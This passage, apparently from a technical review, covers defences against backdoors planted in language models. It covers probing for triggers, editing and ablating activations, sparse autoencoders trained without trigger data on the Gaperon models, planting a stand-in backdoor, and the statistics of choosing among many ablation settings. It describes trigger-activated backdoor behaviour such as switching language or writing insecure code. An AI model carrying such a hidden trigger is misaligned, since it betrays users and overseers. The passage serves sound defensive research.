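A defender can fit such a probe without triggered prompts, but needs them to check which token and layer to probe. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that defenders won't have prompts that activate the backdoor. This objection matters most for that check, before anyone uses the model. Once the model is in use, the defender can run the probe on every prompt, including any that contain the trigger.

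A defender could also limit the damage from editing by editing only when a probe flags the prompt. If the probe wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts, the other 99% stay unedited. But a probe that reads layer 20 at the final prompt token gives its result after most of the prompt's processing is over, so the defender would have to process the prompt again to edit the deployment tag's activations at layer 5. The defender may prefer to withhold the answer instead.

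It is much less certain that a generic direction would work as the edit itself. The vectors for secure code and sentiment failed against the insecure-code backdoor, and ordinary French probes did not detect Gaperon's trigger through most of the network.

*LLM Forensics* contains a closer test of editing without the trigger. Antoun and colleagues trained some of their Gaperon autoencoders on text after removing every example that contained a trigger. At layer 15, some features from these autoencoders steered ordinary English prompts into French 91% of the time and into German 93% of the time. Features from autoencoders trained on text that included the trigger almost never steered prompts into German.

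But the researchers couldn't test whether removing the features stops the backdoor. Passing the activations through these autoencoders even with no feature removed already cut triggered French to 16% and triggered German to zero. Both are below the 50% the researchers required to count an ablation.

Inserting an autoencoder that had never seen the trigger removed the backdoor behavior, but so did inserting some autoencoders trained with plenty of triggers. General reconstruction error could explain both results. Alternatively, an autoencoder that has never seen the trigger may be unable to rebuild its signal, in which case a defender could filter the trigger out without knowing what it is. To separate these explanations, someone would have to measure how well the model still writes ordinary English and French with the autoencoder in place.

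Inserting the autoencoder at layer 26 left enough of the behavior to test feature removal. Removing features reduced triggered French from 75% to 39% and triggered German from 92% to 39%. The table compares the largest drops with those from autoencoders trained on text containing triggers.

| Share of autoencoder training examples with a trigger | Drop in triggered French, layer 26 | Drop in triggered German, layer 26 |
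|---|---|---|
| None | 36 points | 53 points |
| About 0.02% | 6 points | 62 points |
| About 1% | 6 points | 73 points |

The autoencoders trained without triggers did best on French. Their features were poor trigger detectors, with a best F1 of 0.17 for French, so the edit may have worked by removing some of the model's general ability to write French. That would be a serious drawback in a bilingual model, and the researchers didn't check for it by testing ordinary French prompts. They also used triggered prompts to rank the features, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do.

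### Planting a stand-in

A defender can also train a new backdoor with a known trigger into the suspect model and use it to find an edit. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes removing unknown backdoors through internal mechanisms they share with a planted one. The approach depends on how much the planted and unknown backdoors have in common.

In the 8B Gaperon model, Antoun and colleagues found features that detected both of its triggers well in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare. In the 1B model they found none in 10 layers. A stand-in for the unknown trigger may therefore be more useful in larger models, though two model sizes are weak evidence. Gaperon is also a favorable case, because each trigger is three Latin words and switches the language, and the same developers planted both in the same data.

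Adding a backdoor can also move the existing one, as it did in Lin and colleagues' models. The defender should therefore wait until the new training is finished, then choose the edit and apply it in that version of the model.

### Choosing among 480 settings

Suppose the defender now has a candidate direction and some triggered prompts, from a recovered trigger or a stand-in. To vary the strength of an ablation, they can remove a fraction c of the component:

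$$h' = h - c\,v(v \cdot h)$$

The model has 32 layers. The defender considers three sets of positions (the prompt, the response plus the final prompt token, and every position) and five values of c. That makes 32 × 3 × 5 = 480 settings.

Testing each of the 480 settings on 100 prompts takes 48,000 responses. A defender can reduce this by first fixing c = 1, which leaves 96 settings, and testing each on 30 prompts. The defender then tests the ten best at all five strengths, using 100 prompts each time. This takes 2,880 + 5,000 = 7,880 responses, about a sixth as many.

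The defender needs fresh prompts for the final test, because the best score in a large search is partly luck. Imagine that all 480 settings really leave attack success at 10%. With 100 prompts, any one setting has about a 0.8% chance of showing three or fewer successes. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one setting does so would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0078)^{480} \approx 0.98$$

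The defender would almost certainly find a setting that seems to leave 3% when it really leaves 10%. The real chance is lower because neighboring layers behave alike and the settings share prompts, but the best setting would still tend to look better than it is. The same problem affects the best results in *LLM Forensics*, whose confidence intervals don't correct for picking the best of many runs.

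Even on fresh prompts, 3 successes in 100 is a rough estimate. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with p̂ = 0.03, n = 100 and z = 1.96. It runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. With 12 successes in 400, the observed rate is the same and the range narrows to between 1.7% and 5.2%. With none in 100, the upper end is still 3.7%.

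These ranges apply only to the trigger used in the test. If the real trigger is unknown, it matters more whether the edit works on backdoors that weren't used to choose it. The defender should plant several backdoors, choose the setting using some of them, and test it on the rest. If the edit stops 9 of 10 held-out backdoors, the Wilson interval for the share it would stop is 60% to 98%, however many prompts the defender runs on each. That interval applies only to backdoors like the ones tested, so a collection as varied as the one Hughes and colleagues built would help more than thousands of extra prompts with one tag.

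The defender should also test triggers with varied wording. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that trigger words not used in training can also produce harmful responses. An edit that stops the exact tag may miss a fragment or a paraphrase of it. The defender should first check that each variant sets off the backdoor in the unedited model, since any edit will appear to work against a variant that never did.

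A comparison with random directions shows whether the chosen direction matters. The random edit has to change each vector by the same amount, because a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically captures only about 1/64 of a vector's length. Ablating it would barely change anything. A fair control uses a random unit vector r and moves the activation by the size of the real edit:

$$h' = h - c\,(v \cdot h)\,r$$

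If the real direction were no better than a random one, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of suppressing the backdoor better than all 19 random directions.

All of these tests need full-length responses, including any chain of thought, because the behavior can return after a normal opening. Someone also has to read a sample of the responses, since a search for an exact phrase can miss reworded versions.

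Before looking at attack success rates, the defender has to decide how much worse the model may become on ordinary prompts. They might require a capability loss below 1% and a rise in harmful answers of no more than two points, then choose the setting that best suppresses the attack within both limits. The natural baseline is the unedited suspect model, though it may already be damaged. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoored models scored between 7.5 points lower and 10 points higher than cleanly fine-tuned models on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. Comparing the edited model with a clean version as well, if one is available, shows whether a change after the edit is new damage or a partial repair.
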